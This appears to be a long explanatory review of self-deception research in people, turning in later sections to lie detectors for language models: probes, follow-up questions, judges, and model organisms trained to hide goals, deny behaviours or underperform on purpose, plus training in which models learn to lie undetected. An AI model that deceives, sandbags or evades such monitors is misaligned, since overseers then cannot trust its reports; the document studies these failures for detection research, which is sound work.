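People who had to praise Mark stopped watching sooner when the flattering videos came first. They then had a better opinion of him, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. The reverse happened among those who had to criticise him. Smith and colleagues conclude that a financial motive to persuade led people to process information in a biased way, which convinced them of their own case and so made them more persuasive.

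The experiment gives good evidence that an incentive to persuade affects which information people gather, and that their opinions shift accordingly. But people could stop watching early without wanting to deceive themselves. Someone who needs nice things to say about Mark and has just watched him return a wallet already has something to say, and watching more videos takes time. Her good opinion of him may reflect only what she has seen, and it is self-deception only if she treats that as the full picture.

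It is also hard to tell whether a participant's opinion of Mark made her speech convincing. A participant who noticed more good things about him might like him more and also have more to put in the speech. To separate the effect of her opinion from the effect of having more material, researchers would need people who had seen the same videos but held different opinions of him for some unrelated reason, much as the coloured balls gave equally good performers different levels of confidence.

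### From the laboratory to a sincere falsehood

By the end of 2026, nobody outside these teams appears to have published a repeat of any of the three laboratory experiments. In *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues rechecked the analysis of a later study of debating competitions, which used a different design. The finding that people become more confident when they have to persuade someone is still fairly well supported, because it appeared in both Munich experiments and, in a different form, in the work of two other teams. But both of those teams included von Hippel, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

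The changes in belief are also small. A seller who is 55% sure that her gearbox is sound and talks herself up to 61% still doesn't believe what she is saying when she tells the buyer that it is definitely sound. A perfect mismatch detector that measured degrees of belief would still flag her. The Munich contestants could also exaggerate to the employers beyond what they had come to believe. These experiments suggest that people narrow the gap between what they say and what they believe when they have a reason to persuade, but none of them shows someone moving from knowing that a claim is false to sincerely believing it.

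Schwardmann and van der Weele chose face-to-face interviews because Trivers's theory gives an important role to the physical signs that betray a speaker. The other two teams used written messages, an essay about a quiz and a speech about Mark, so reviewers couldn't see the writer fidget or hear a voice tremble. If confident writers are more persuasive on paper, it can't be because they hide their nerves better. They may have put more effort into their essays or found better arguments.

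## Whether the risk of being caught is what drives self-deception

Trivers claims both that people come to believe what they have to argue for and that they do so because listeners might catch them lying. The first claim could be true without the second. For example, a seller who spends an afternoon thinking up reasons why her car's gearbox is sound may convince herself even if no buyer would detect a lie.

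Only the second claim makes self-deception a response to lie detection. It predicts that, other things being equal, people will deceive themselves more when listeners are more likely to catch a lie. In the earlier model, for instance, the seller switched from lying to self-deception once the probability of detection rose above 0.4.

Natural selection could also have left people with a fixed habit of self-deception that doesn't vary with the current risk of being caught. In that case, an experiment that found no effect of this risk on people's beliefs would reveal little about how the habit evolved. But it would suggest that a better lie detector wouldn't make people deceive themselves more.

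### Forgetting what one has to hide

The psychologists Hui Jing Lu and Lei Chang have come closest to a direct test. They reason that high-status people are better at catching lies, so people should deceive themselves more when deceiving someone of high status. In experiments they published in 2014, people who were deceiving a high-status person reported fewer of the items they had studied than they did later, when that person was no longer involved. Lu and Chang see this as temporary forgetting, a form of self-deception that would do little harm because the memories return afterwards. But participants may have remembered the items and chosen not to report them.

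Lu (2016), in *Adaptive Malleability of Memory*, tested people's memory before they were due to meet anyone. In the first of two studies, 152 students memorised 30 Chinese words, expecting that someone would later ask which words they had learned. A note beside each word told them whether to hide or admit that they had learned it. Some expected to face a teacher, and the rest another student.

After a five-minute distraction, each student took one of two tests. Both tests gave the first character of every word. In the deliberate test, students tried to recall the words they had studied. In the spontaneous test, they wrote down the first word that came to mind and then checked whether it had been on the list. Lu never had the students carry out the deception.

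In the second study, 120 participants learned the words before they knew anything about the person they would deceive. Lu then used a rigged draw to set that person's status. Some participants expected the person to evaluate their answers to a personality test, which was meant to make the person seem superior, while others expected to do the evaluating. The table gives the average share of words participants remembered.

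| Person to deceive | Deliberate test: words to hide | Deliberate test: other words | Spontaneous test: words to hide | Spontaneous test: other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (study 1) | 36% | 35% | 21% | 32% |
| Student (study 1) | 36% | 38% | 28% | 29% |
| Higher status (study 2) | 35% | 36% | 18% | 24% |
| Lower status (study 2) | 42% | 40% | 25% | 24% |

When people expected to deceive someone of high status, the words they had to hide came to mind less often than the others, but not when they expected to deceive someone of low status. If status had no effect, a contrast this large would occur by chance about one time in forty in each study, so the results are reasonable evidence of an effect on memory.

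However, it is hard to see how this kind of forgetting would help a liar. The teacher was going to ask which words the student had learned. Answering takes deliberate recall, and students recalled the words they had to hide as well as the others. A student who could recall a word and denied having seen it would be lying, and a perfect mismatch detector would flag her. Lu instead interprets the results to mean that self-deceivers honestly try to remember, so their deliberate recall stays intact, while the words they need to hide stop coming to mind unprompted. That might keep a student from blurting out a word, but it doesn't give her a false belief about what she learned.

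### What status might stand for

Even if the forgetting is real, a person's status isn't the same as the risk of detection. Lu didn't ask the participants in either study how likely they thought they were to get caught. A teacher may be better than a student at spotting lies, which would raise the detection probability p in the seller's model, but a teacher can also punish lies more severely, which would raise the penalty L. Raising either one makes self-deception more attractive relative to lying, so Lu's results could fit the model even if participants thought the teacher no more likely to catch them.

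Anxiety is another possible explanation, especially in the second study, where the high-status person would judge the participant. General nervousness should have made people worse at remembering all the words, but they remembered the words they could admit to about equally well whoever they expected to face. They might still have felt uneasy about particular words. A student who dreads deceiving her teacher may avoid thinking about the words that remind her of it. She would do that to feel better, regardless of the risk of being caught.

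*The Influence of Moral Standards on Self-Deception in Deceptive Behavior* also suggests that conscience plays a part. In its experiments, people who cheated by choice showed signs of holding false beliefs, but people who deceived on the host's instructions did not. If both groups ran a similar risk of detection, that risk can't explain the difference. Guilt might explain it, since people following orders have less to excuse. But Lu's finding of an effect is then puzzling, because those participants were also following instructions.

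### Debaters whom nobody suspects of lying

If the risk of detection drives self-deception, beliefs shouldn't shift much where nobody is trying to catch a lie. Competitive debating is a good test because the organisers assign sides at random and everyone knows it, so a debater who argues a case she doesn't believe isn't lying.

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then answered questions just before they spoke, with prizes for accuracy. For the motion that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, for example, they estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, did the UK more harm than good.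 Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Leaving out their own debate meant they judged the strength of the case rather than their own skill.

After only fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters rated the facts that suited their side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did, and were about 6 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. After an hour of hearing each other's arguments, the gap was 5 points for the facts and 8 points for confidence. Most of the gap on facts remained the next day at the online tournaments, where the researchers asked again. These shifts are fairly small, about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory experiments, but the debaters argue assigned positions for fun and knew that a lottery had chosen their side.

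Debaters have some reason to hide their doubts, because a half-hearted speaker may lose points even if nobody thinks she is lying. But the evidence that believing their own case helps them win is weak. Debaters who believed the facts that favored their side before they knew which side they would argue scored slightly higher, but this could easily be chance. Schwardmann and colleagues say that their experiment can't distinguish Trivers's theory from the view that people persuade themselves as a by-product of preparing a case.

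The by-product view has some support. On average, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounts for an estimated 44% of the shift in confidence, but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. Something else must explain the rest, but it needn't be the risk of being caught. Debaters may, for example, have been less critical of the arguments for their own side.

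The online tournaments also tested whether people deceive themselves less when errors are expensive, as the seller's model predicts. Schwardmann and colleagues randomly set the prize for an accurate answer at either €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was about 8 points in both cases. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5 with the larger prize, but this drop could be due to chance. Judging by how well the neutral adjudicators did on the same questions, the bias cost debaters about €0.19 per question with the small prize and €2 with the large one. Even €2 may be too little to matter, or people may not be able to switch the bias off easily.

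Experience made more difference than money, at least for factual beliefs, where the gap was about 4 points among the more experienced debaters and 10 among the rest. If self-persuasion helped a lot in winning people over, one might expect the best persuaders to show more of it, but experienced debaters may have learned to sound convinced without it.

### Taking a side with nobody to convince

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, went further and removed the audience almost entirely. They ran ten experiments with 3,104 people to study how an incentive to take a side affects beliefs. In the first experiment, participants read about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for embezzlement, and learned for certain whether he was guilty. They then played his defence lawyer or prosecutor in a computer game. Defence lawyers had to press the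 space bar within two seconds whenever the word "GUILTY" appeared under his photograph.

Sincerity doesn't make pressing a space bar more convincing. Yet defenders thought that Harrison's good deeds, such as carrying an old woman's groceries upstairs, reflected his true self more than his bad ones, such as stealing a bike. On average, defenders rated the good deeds 7.2 and the bad ones 4.8, while prosecutors rated them 5.9 and 6.4.

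In a later experiment, just expecting to advocate was enough to affect participants' judgments. They were told they would design an advert for or against a stranger in a mock election, with $5 at stake. Before designing it, they saw that the stranger had admitted some wrong answers in a quiz and lied about others. Participants who were going to campaign for the stranger thought the honest answers reflected the stranger's true self much more than the lies did (6.3 against 4.5), while those who were going to campaign against the stranger saw almost no difference (5.9 against 5.7).

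Practising lawyers showed the bias too. When Melnikoff and Strohminger asked 200 of them to imagine being hired by one side in a trade secrets dispute, their views of the defendant's character shifted towards that side. The bias also appeared in another 200 lawyers who could win $200 by correctly guessing whether the defendant had stolen the secrets. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, found that law students overrated their side's chances within 40 minutes of being assigned to it. Reminding them that prediction requires a more neutral perspective than advocacy didn't help.

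Nobody can check what a person's "true self" is, and people may simply warm to whoever they are working for, so the ratings are better evidence of partiality than of false belief. Even so, the risk of detection doesn't easily explain them, because there was no lie to detect. If this is a habit that evolved for persuading people, taking a side seems to be enough to trigger it, whatever the current risk of being caught.

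An older experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, included in a review by Schwardmann and colleagues, suggests that it matters a great deal when people learn which side they are on. Pairs of people negotiated a settlement in a fictitious lawsuit. If they knew their sides before reading the case materials, their ideas of a fair settlement were about $26,000 further apart than if they learned their sides afterwards. Both groups had the same reasons to persuade their opponents and ran the same risk of seeming insincere, but only one group read the evidence with a side in mind. A later replication found an effect about half as large. A wish to persuade may still have caused the biased reading, but it had much less effect on people who had already read the evidence.

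People can deceive themselves even when they aren't trying to persuade anyone. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, people who had seen the answers to a test overpredicted their later scores. Most of this overprediction came from those who scored high on a questionnaire about self-deception, and their predictions stayed too high for longer. A general tendency to manage other people's impressions was not significantly related to the overprediction. The experiment was small, but nothing in it suggests that participants were inflating their predictions for an audience.

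### Overconfident students and their classmates

A study of London undergraduates is more favourable to Trivers. In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) asked 73 first-year students to predict the grade and rank that they and their classmates would get on the next assignment. They did this after their first small-group tutorial, when nearly all had known each other for three weeks at most, and earned £1 for each exact prediction.

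Lamba and Nityananda measured self-deception as the grade a student predicted for herself minus the grade she received. They measured her deception of others as the median grade her classmates predicted for her minus the grade she received. After they controlled for actual performance, the correlation between the two measures was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks. Six weeks later the correlations were 0.40 and 0.47, so the link hadn't weakened as the students got to know each other better.

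Once the grade, a, is held constant, subtracting it from both measures changes nothing. Among students who received the same grade, then, those who expected more of themselves also impressed their classmates more. This fits the idea that self-deception helps people deceive others, but there are more ordinary explanations.

One possible explanation is that everyone had good evidence and the grade was a fluke. Suppose a student usually earns 70, and her classmates can tell from the discussion that she is good. They all predict 70, and she gets 60 because she misread the question. She would count as self-deceived and her classmates as deceived under the study's measure, although everyone made a sensible guess. This is plausible because neither the students' own predictions nor their classmates' correlated with actual grades in the first week. A single grade that nobody could predict is a poor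 measure of ability, so controlling for it doesn't rule out that the confident students really were better.

Alternatively, the classmates may simply have taken confidence as a sign of ability. *This Examined Life* discusses related studies in which overconfident people seemed capable because they were calm and spoke in a confident, factual tone. They generally avoided bold claims that others could easily refute. Lamba and Nityananda also found that classmates underrated students who underrated themselves, as one would expect if people just pick up on each other's confidence. Trivers's theory can explain this only if those students gained something by seeming worse than they were. Lamba and Nityananda suggest that people may sometimes make themselves seem worse in order to avoid conflict or extra work, but nothing indicates that these students did.

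### The missing experiments

No published study appears to vary the chance of catching a lie while measuring what the speaker privately believes. Schwardmann and van der Weele came close in the Munich sessions where they warned contestants about trained employers, but they left those sessions out of their article.

An experiment could directly test whether the risk of being caught drives self-deception. Volunteers take a test and then try to convince an interviewer that they did well. Everyone can win the same prize and faces the same penalty if the interviewer concludes they are lying. The interviewer has a lie detector, and the experimenters truthfully tell some volunteers that it catches 10% of lies and others that it catches 80%, with equally few false alarms. Before the interviews, the volunteers bet on their own results, and the interviewers never see the bets. If the risk of being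 caught does drive self-deception, the bets should be more overconfident in the 80% group.

A third group would face a fact check that catches 80% of false claims, whether or not the speaker believes them. These volunteers would have as much reason to be nervous, but believing a false claim wouldn't protect them. If they became as overconfident as the volunteers who faced the accurate lie detector, nerves or high stakes would be the more likely explanation. If only the volunteers facing the lie detector became more overconfident, that would be strong evidence for Trivers's theory.

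The bets would have to make an inflated belief expensive. In Munich, a belief 20 points too high cost only six cents on average, so the seller's model implies that even a slight risk of detection would make self-deception worthwhile, and the 10% and 80% groups might not differ. Raising the prize for the bet from €3 to €50 would raise that cost to about €1. If a successful claim earned €3 and getting caught cost €2, self-deception would then be better than lying only when the detection probability was above 1/(3 + 2), or 20%, so the 10% group should prefer to lie and the 80% group to deceive themselves. Judging from the Munich data, the experiment would also need roughly 1,400 people to have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups.

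Trivers's theory also assumes that a false belief protects a speaker from physiological lie detection. Apparently no one has published an experiment that gives the same polygraph test to people with a sincere false memory and to people who tell the same falsehood as a lie. The malpractice suit that Langleben and colleagues described is suggestive, but nobody could establish what had happened.

Such an experiment could use a film of a car leaving the scene of an accident. One group sees a red car, and misleading questions later cause them to remember it as blue. A second group sees the red car, remembers it correctly and gets paid to say it was blue. A third group sees a blue car and says so. An examiner who doesn't know who is in which group then tests everyone. If belief is enough to pass, people with the false memory should have results like those of people who saw a blue car. If their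 bodies still respond to the original colour, their results should be closer to the liars'.

Even if people clearly passed the test with a belief the experimenters had planted, that wouldn't show that people can produce such a belief themselves when they need one. To test that, a fourth group could see the red car, learn that they will earn money for convincing the examiner it was blue, and have a week to talk themselves into believing it.

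## What it means for a language model to believe what it says

An experimenter who plants a false memory in a witness can be fairly sure that the witness now believes it. It is harder to be sure what a language model believes. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, calculating what is likely to come next. If it writes that a car's gearbox is sound, a mismatch detector has to compare that statement with a belief, and it isn't obvious what in the program would count as one.

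In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt a practical account of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this account, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. The system doesn't have to be conscious or store the belief as a sentence inside its program.

We infer beliefs from actions by assuming we know what someone wants. If a woman who hates getting wet takes an umbrella, she probably expects rain. Researchers can do the same with animals, which mostly want food, safety and mates. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A chatbot that only talks also takes no other actions they could compare with its words.

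### Whether one belief explains many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the idea of belief helps predict what models do. In one of their three settings, each model read the records of 500 patients who might have chronic kidney disease and answered 16 separate prompts about each patient. For some prompts, the model estimated how likely the disease was. For others, it decided whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

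A model with a consistent belief should give answers that agree with each other. For example, if a bet wins two points when a patient is ill and loses one otherwise, it is worth taking when the chance of illness is above one third. A model that puts the chance at 40% should therefore take the bet. If told to act whenever the chance is above one third, it should also say yes to acting.

Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

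log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z)),

where P is the chance that the model says yes. They fitted α and β separately for each prompt and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They then estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Asking such a model only for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all its other answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and some acted only at higher confidence when the same decision was described as a bet.

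This is good evidence that capable models behave as if they have beliefs, but these tasks gave the models no reason to misreport those beliefs. A lie detector is for cases where a model has such a reason. Researchers then have to find evidence of the belief outside the suspect statement.

Researchers can ask the same question in neutral settings and check whether the answer is always the same. They can also check whether the model uses the information in other tasks. A model that denies knowing a user's gender, for instance, may still choose feminine word endings when it translates her diary into French. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and may state there outright that they know something and should deny it.

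All of this evidence can mislead. The belief may change between the neutral setting and the suspect one, the feminine endings may be a habit, and the written reasoning may not match the calculations that produced the answer.

### How the detectors work

A probe checks a model's internal activity for signs of lying. As the model processes text, each of its layers turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers. Researchers collect these numbers for statements they have labelled honest or dishonest, then choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum tends to be higher for dishonest statements than for honest ones. To check a new statement, they calculate its weighted sum and flag the statement if the sum is above a threshold.

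The probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be dishonesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models told to play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random lie higher than a random honest statement. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

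On Llama 3.3 70B, one of the probes scored 0.901 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same character instructions, its score fell to 0.328, so it usually rated the true answer as more dishonest. A model playing a flat-earther disobeys its instructions if it says that the Earth is round, and many of the probes seem to have learned to detect disobedience. A new probe, trained partly on examples in which the false answer followed the instructions, scored 0.976 on the same test.

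A second approach asks the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you lie in the last message?" Researchers can use the answer itself, measure how strongly the model leans towards yes, or apply a probe as it answers. Another version asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern of answers that tends to follow a lie.

A follow-up question gives the model new text to process, so the answer may not show what the model believed earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a model told to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the program always picks the most likely next piece of text, every run is identical up to that point. If it then picks with some randomness when the user asks for the number, one run may produce 7 and another 3. Since the runs were identical before the question, the model can't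 have already settled on 7 in one and 3 in the other. A confession could likewise be made up in response to the question.

The third approach has a second model read the conversation, including the written reasoning, and judge whether the first model lied. This is simple and often works well, but it depends on the written reasoning revealing the lie. Smith and colleagues accept such evidence for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. They warn that later models may be able to deceive without writing out their plans.

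### Gemini as Qwen

Before researchers trust any of these detectors, they need to test it on statements they know to be lies and statements they know to be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that good examples of lies are hard to find. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be reacting to the name, as an opossum plays dead when threatened. In other apparent lies, the model may be playing a role, and in some cases the prompt meant to produce a lie may instead change what the model believes.

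In their example of a changed belief, they gave Google's model Gemini a system prompt (the background instructions that a developer supplies before a conversation) saying that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. Since it normally says that it is Gemini, a researcher might label the claim a lie.

But Gemini still claimed to be Qwen when a user said, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" It gave up the claim only after long questioning with strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen, or when given contrived prompts designed to override its instructions. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was a sincere falsehood, and a mismatch detector should not flag it.

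Open role-play looks different. When the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same request to stop was enough to bring Gemini back to its usual identity. The request also worked almost every time with prompts from MASK, a set of tests for dishonesty in AI. In one prompt, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the site was secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its posture and its steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

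The secret agent is therefore like the actor playing Hamlet, since it is doubtful that the model is presenting its words as true.

The Qwen case is less certain than the contrast suggests. Companies often give an assistant a name of their own, and a model may learn to keep that name whatever users say. A request to stop role-playing might have no effect because the developer never described the name as a role. Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was only following instructions, and rejected this partly because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't produce the same persistence. But "pretend" also marks the identity as a role the model can drop. Evidence of belief would be better if Gemini relied on being Qwen in another task, such as working out which company's documentation applied to it.

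A definition of lying must also specify whose belief counts. Von Klinski and colleagues compare a statement with the model's "default belief", which is what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, Gemini lies when it says it is Qwen, and a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the earth is flat. They chose the definition because a false claim can harm users whatever led the model to make it. But a detector built to this standard would treat some sincere false statements as lies.

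Even the beliefs of the ordinary assistant vary from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and give several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which reasoning came before them. A neutral answer from one run is therefore useful but imperfect evidence of what the model believes in another.

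### Model organisms that may not be lying

To get lies that don't depend on a prompt, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to show a fault. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that training a model to say something false doesn't make it a liar. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe the sky is blue, might have come to believe the sky is green, or might have learned the words as a reflex.

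Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed seven families of model organisms released by other researchers. They found little evidence that the models in most of these families believed the opposite of what they said. For three of the families, the original researchers had checked only that the models behaved as intended.

Many of these model organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is bad at describing itself. Before being trained as a model organism, it wrongly answered yes to four of 22 questions such as whether it had a hidden objective. If an ordinary model confesses to a secret it doesn't have, a model organism's confession is weak evidence that it knows its own secret.

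Cooney and colleagues therefore made 13 new model organisms by training seven hidden behaviours into two versions of Qwen, leaving out one combination because the model didn't lie consistently enough. One model silently assumes that the user is female, and another deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong in English but not in other languages. All of them deny the behaviour when asked. To make each model, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt, recorded the model's responses, had another model tidy them up, and then trained the original model to respond that way without the prompt.

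Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Since the training had also shaped the reasoning, they tested some of the models on new kinds of task. For example, the models with a secret about gender had to translate sentences whose grammar depended on the user's gender. The older Qwen version relied on its trained belief in 60% of cases, and the newer one in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new questions. The researchers report no such test for the other four behaviours, so the evidence of belief there is mostly the written reasoning.

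### How well the detectors did

Cooney and colleagues first tested their detectors on lies they had prompted models to tell. They asked 31 models quiz questions that the models could answer correctly, with system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, but they did much worse on the trained model organisms. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest statements not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

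| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a judge that read the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies.

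Part of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary conversations. A detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest statements has a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, even if it usually scores lies higher. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also falls, but less steeply for the two probes.

The training itself seems to have weakened the "Did you lie?" probe. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, instead of training it to, this probe reached 0.85. The other two detectors in the table were close to chance in that test too, so they seem to have trouble with this kind of secret whether the model is prompted or trained to keep it.

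The judge's score of 0.82 is partly an artefact of how the researchers chose the lies. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. A judge that catches 95% of the revealed lies and none of the others catches 57 out of 100. But if the researchers keep only lies that they can verify from the reasoning, they test the judge on just those 60, and its true positive rate appears to be 95%. The judge needs written reasoning to work well. On prompted lies, it scored above 0.9 for most models, but between 0.52 and 0.60 for Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning in this way.

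Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model is lying requires showing that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method has already exposed. A model that never revealed its belief in its reasoning or in any other task would not qualify for the test, although a good detector would be most valuable for such a model.

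### More favourable results

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a larger training set and more complex probes. The training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations, about half of which include a statement that the model should know is false. In most of these, the conversation itself contains the evidence that the statement is false, for example when an assistant gives a false answer and then insists that it was accurate.

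The researchers count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it after they remove an incentive to say otherwise, or if the model had to learn it to do well in training. This definition is broader than one based on written reasoning, and it let them test their probes on several kinds of lie that a reader can't identify from the conversation alone.

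One test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then gave it an answer key that pointed to a different letter, and it sometimes switched. Switching could be honest, because the model may have reasonably trusted the key. But the researchers also had the model say that it would have given the same answer without the key, which was untrue even if the key had changed what it believed. On all but the smallest models, their most complex probe detected 53% to 97% of the lies, with false alarms on at most 7% of honest answers.

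Another test used politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often repeat the government's position. The probes separated false answers from true ones almost perfectly on all but the smallest model. The researchers labelled answers by whether they were false, and assumed that the models knew the truth. The result suggests that the models represent these answers as false, but a probe that had learned to recognise the style of official statements might do equally well.

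Hollinsworth and colleagues also made a model organism that lies to only some users. If the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies having this goal. If the system prompt identifies the user as being on the free tier, the model has no such goal, so its denial is honest. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of those to free users. This is strong evidence that the probe responds to more than the words of a denial, though it might be detecting that the goal is active rather than that the model is lying about it.

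They also tested their probe on seven of the model organisms made by Cooney and colleagues, all based on the newer Qwen version. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. They estimate that reading several layers and many pieces of text at once, instead of a single layer at a single point, accounts for at least 0.09 of the difference. Some of the rest may come from the larger training set, the different honest statements used for comparison, or the choice of the newer Qwen version, which had used the gender secret more consistently. The study didn't separate these effects.

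The gap also looks smaller at a strict threshold. With the written reasoning removed and the threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest answers, the new probe caught a median of 37% of the lies told by the same seven models. That corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, not far above the 0.65 in the earlier study, although the two studies set their thresholds differently. The new probe usually scores lies higher than honest answers, but it misses most lies when false alarms have to be rare. It was also not clearly better than asking a follow-up question. Across these seven models and the Bird Labs one, how strongly a model leaned toward yes or no when asked "Did you respond truthfully?" gave a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the probe.

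Hollinsworth and colleagues' work has the same circularity, because for the hidden goals they also kept only lies that a reader of the written reasoning had flagged. The probe did worst on the model that underperforms in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63, and they suggest that this model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when they added an example of the model answering a mathematics question wrongly to the conversation before asking. They interpret this as the example making the model aware of its goal. But the example also gave evidence against the model's denial that it had the goal, which made the denial more like the falsehoods in the probe's training set.

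## Whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest

So far the detectors have examined models after training. A developer could also use one during training by giving the model a low score whenever the detector flags an answer as a lie. This could have three results. The model might start to report what it believes. It might go on lying, but only in ways the detector doesn't flag. Or its beliefs might change, so that it sincerely makes the false claims it used to make as lies. A developer who watches only the detector can't tell these results apart, because the flags stop in all three cases.

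The model doesn't have to intend any of this, just as people don't have to plan their self-deception in Trivers's theory. In this kind of training, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training strengthens whatever led to a high score, whether that was honesty, a lie the detector missed, or a mistaken belief.

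*Thoughts on solving deep deception*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an example that involves no thinking. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop the simulated organisms he was studying from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his program measured the new organism's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and start again afterwards, because selection favoured any that passed the test, including those that copied themselves quickly outside it. Ofria eventually solved the problem by monitoring the organisms continuously instead of testing them separately.

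### Training on 65,000 pairs of answers

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when training with a lie detector produces honest models and when it produces models that lie undetected. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. An answer counts as deceptive if the background facts directly contradict it. In one example, the model works inside an app that has mistakenly recommended unsuitable material to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one says everything has been working normally.

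Cundy and Gleave assume that a developer has expensive reviewers who can recognise these lies and cheap reviewers who can't, and who tend to prefer the lies to the truth. A probe trained on 5% of the examples determines which answers the expensive reviewers see. In the simulated scoring, a lie gets 2 points, the highest score, if the probe misses it and −1 if the probe flags it. A truthful answer gets 1 point, even if the probe wrongly flags it, because the expensive reviewer then clears it.

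They compared two training methods, DPO and GRPO. Both started from a version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B that they had first trained briefly on the preferred answers. In DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers and never gets a score for its own answers. In GRPO, the model explores by writing eight answers to each question. A separate scoring model, trained on the same fixed pairs, rates the eight answers, and training favours those that score above their average. Both methods also include an adjustable pull towards the starting model, which limits how far training can change the model's answers.

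Another model, GPT-4o, then judged how many of the trained models' answers to new questions were deceptive. The table gives some of the results.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector catches | Pull towards the starting model | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | Standard | 93% |
| GRPO | 68% | Weak | About 90% |
| GRPO | 68% | Strong | Approaching 0% |
| GRPO | 95% | Standard | 8% |
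| DPO | 82% | Standard | 15% |
| DPO | About 90% | Very weak | Under 10% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. More than 85% of the trained model's answers were then deceptive, and the detector used in training flagged almost none of them. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed under 25% for realistic detectors. The original Llama gave deceptive answers to 22% of the questions. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human judges 91% of the time, so the lowest figures in the table are approximate.

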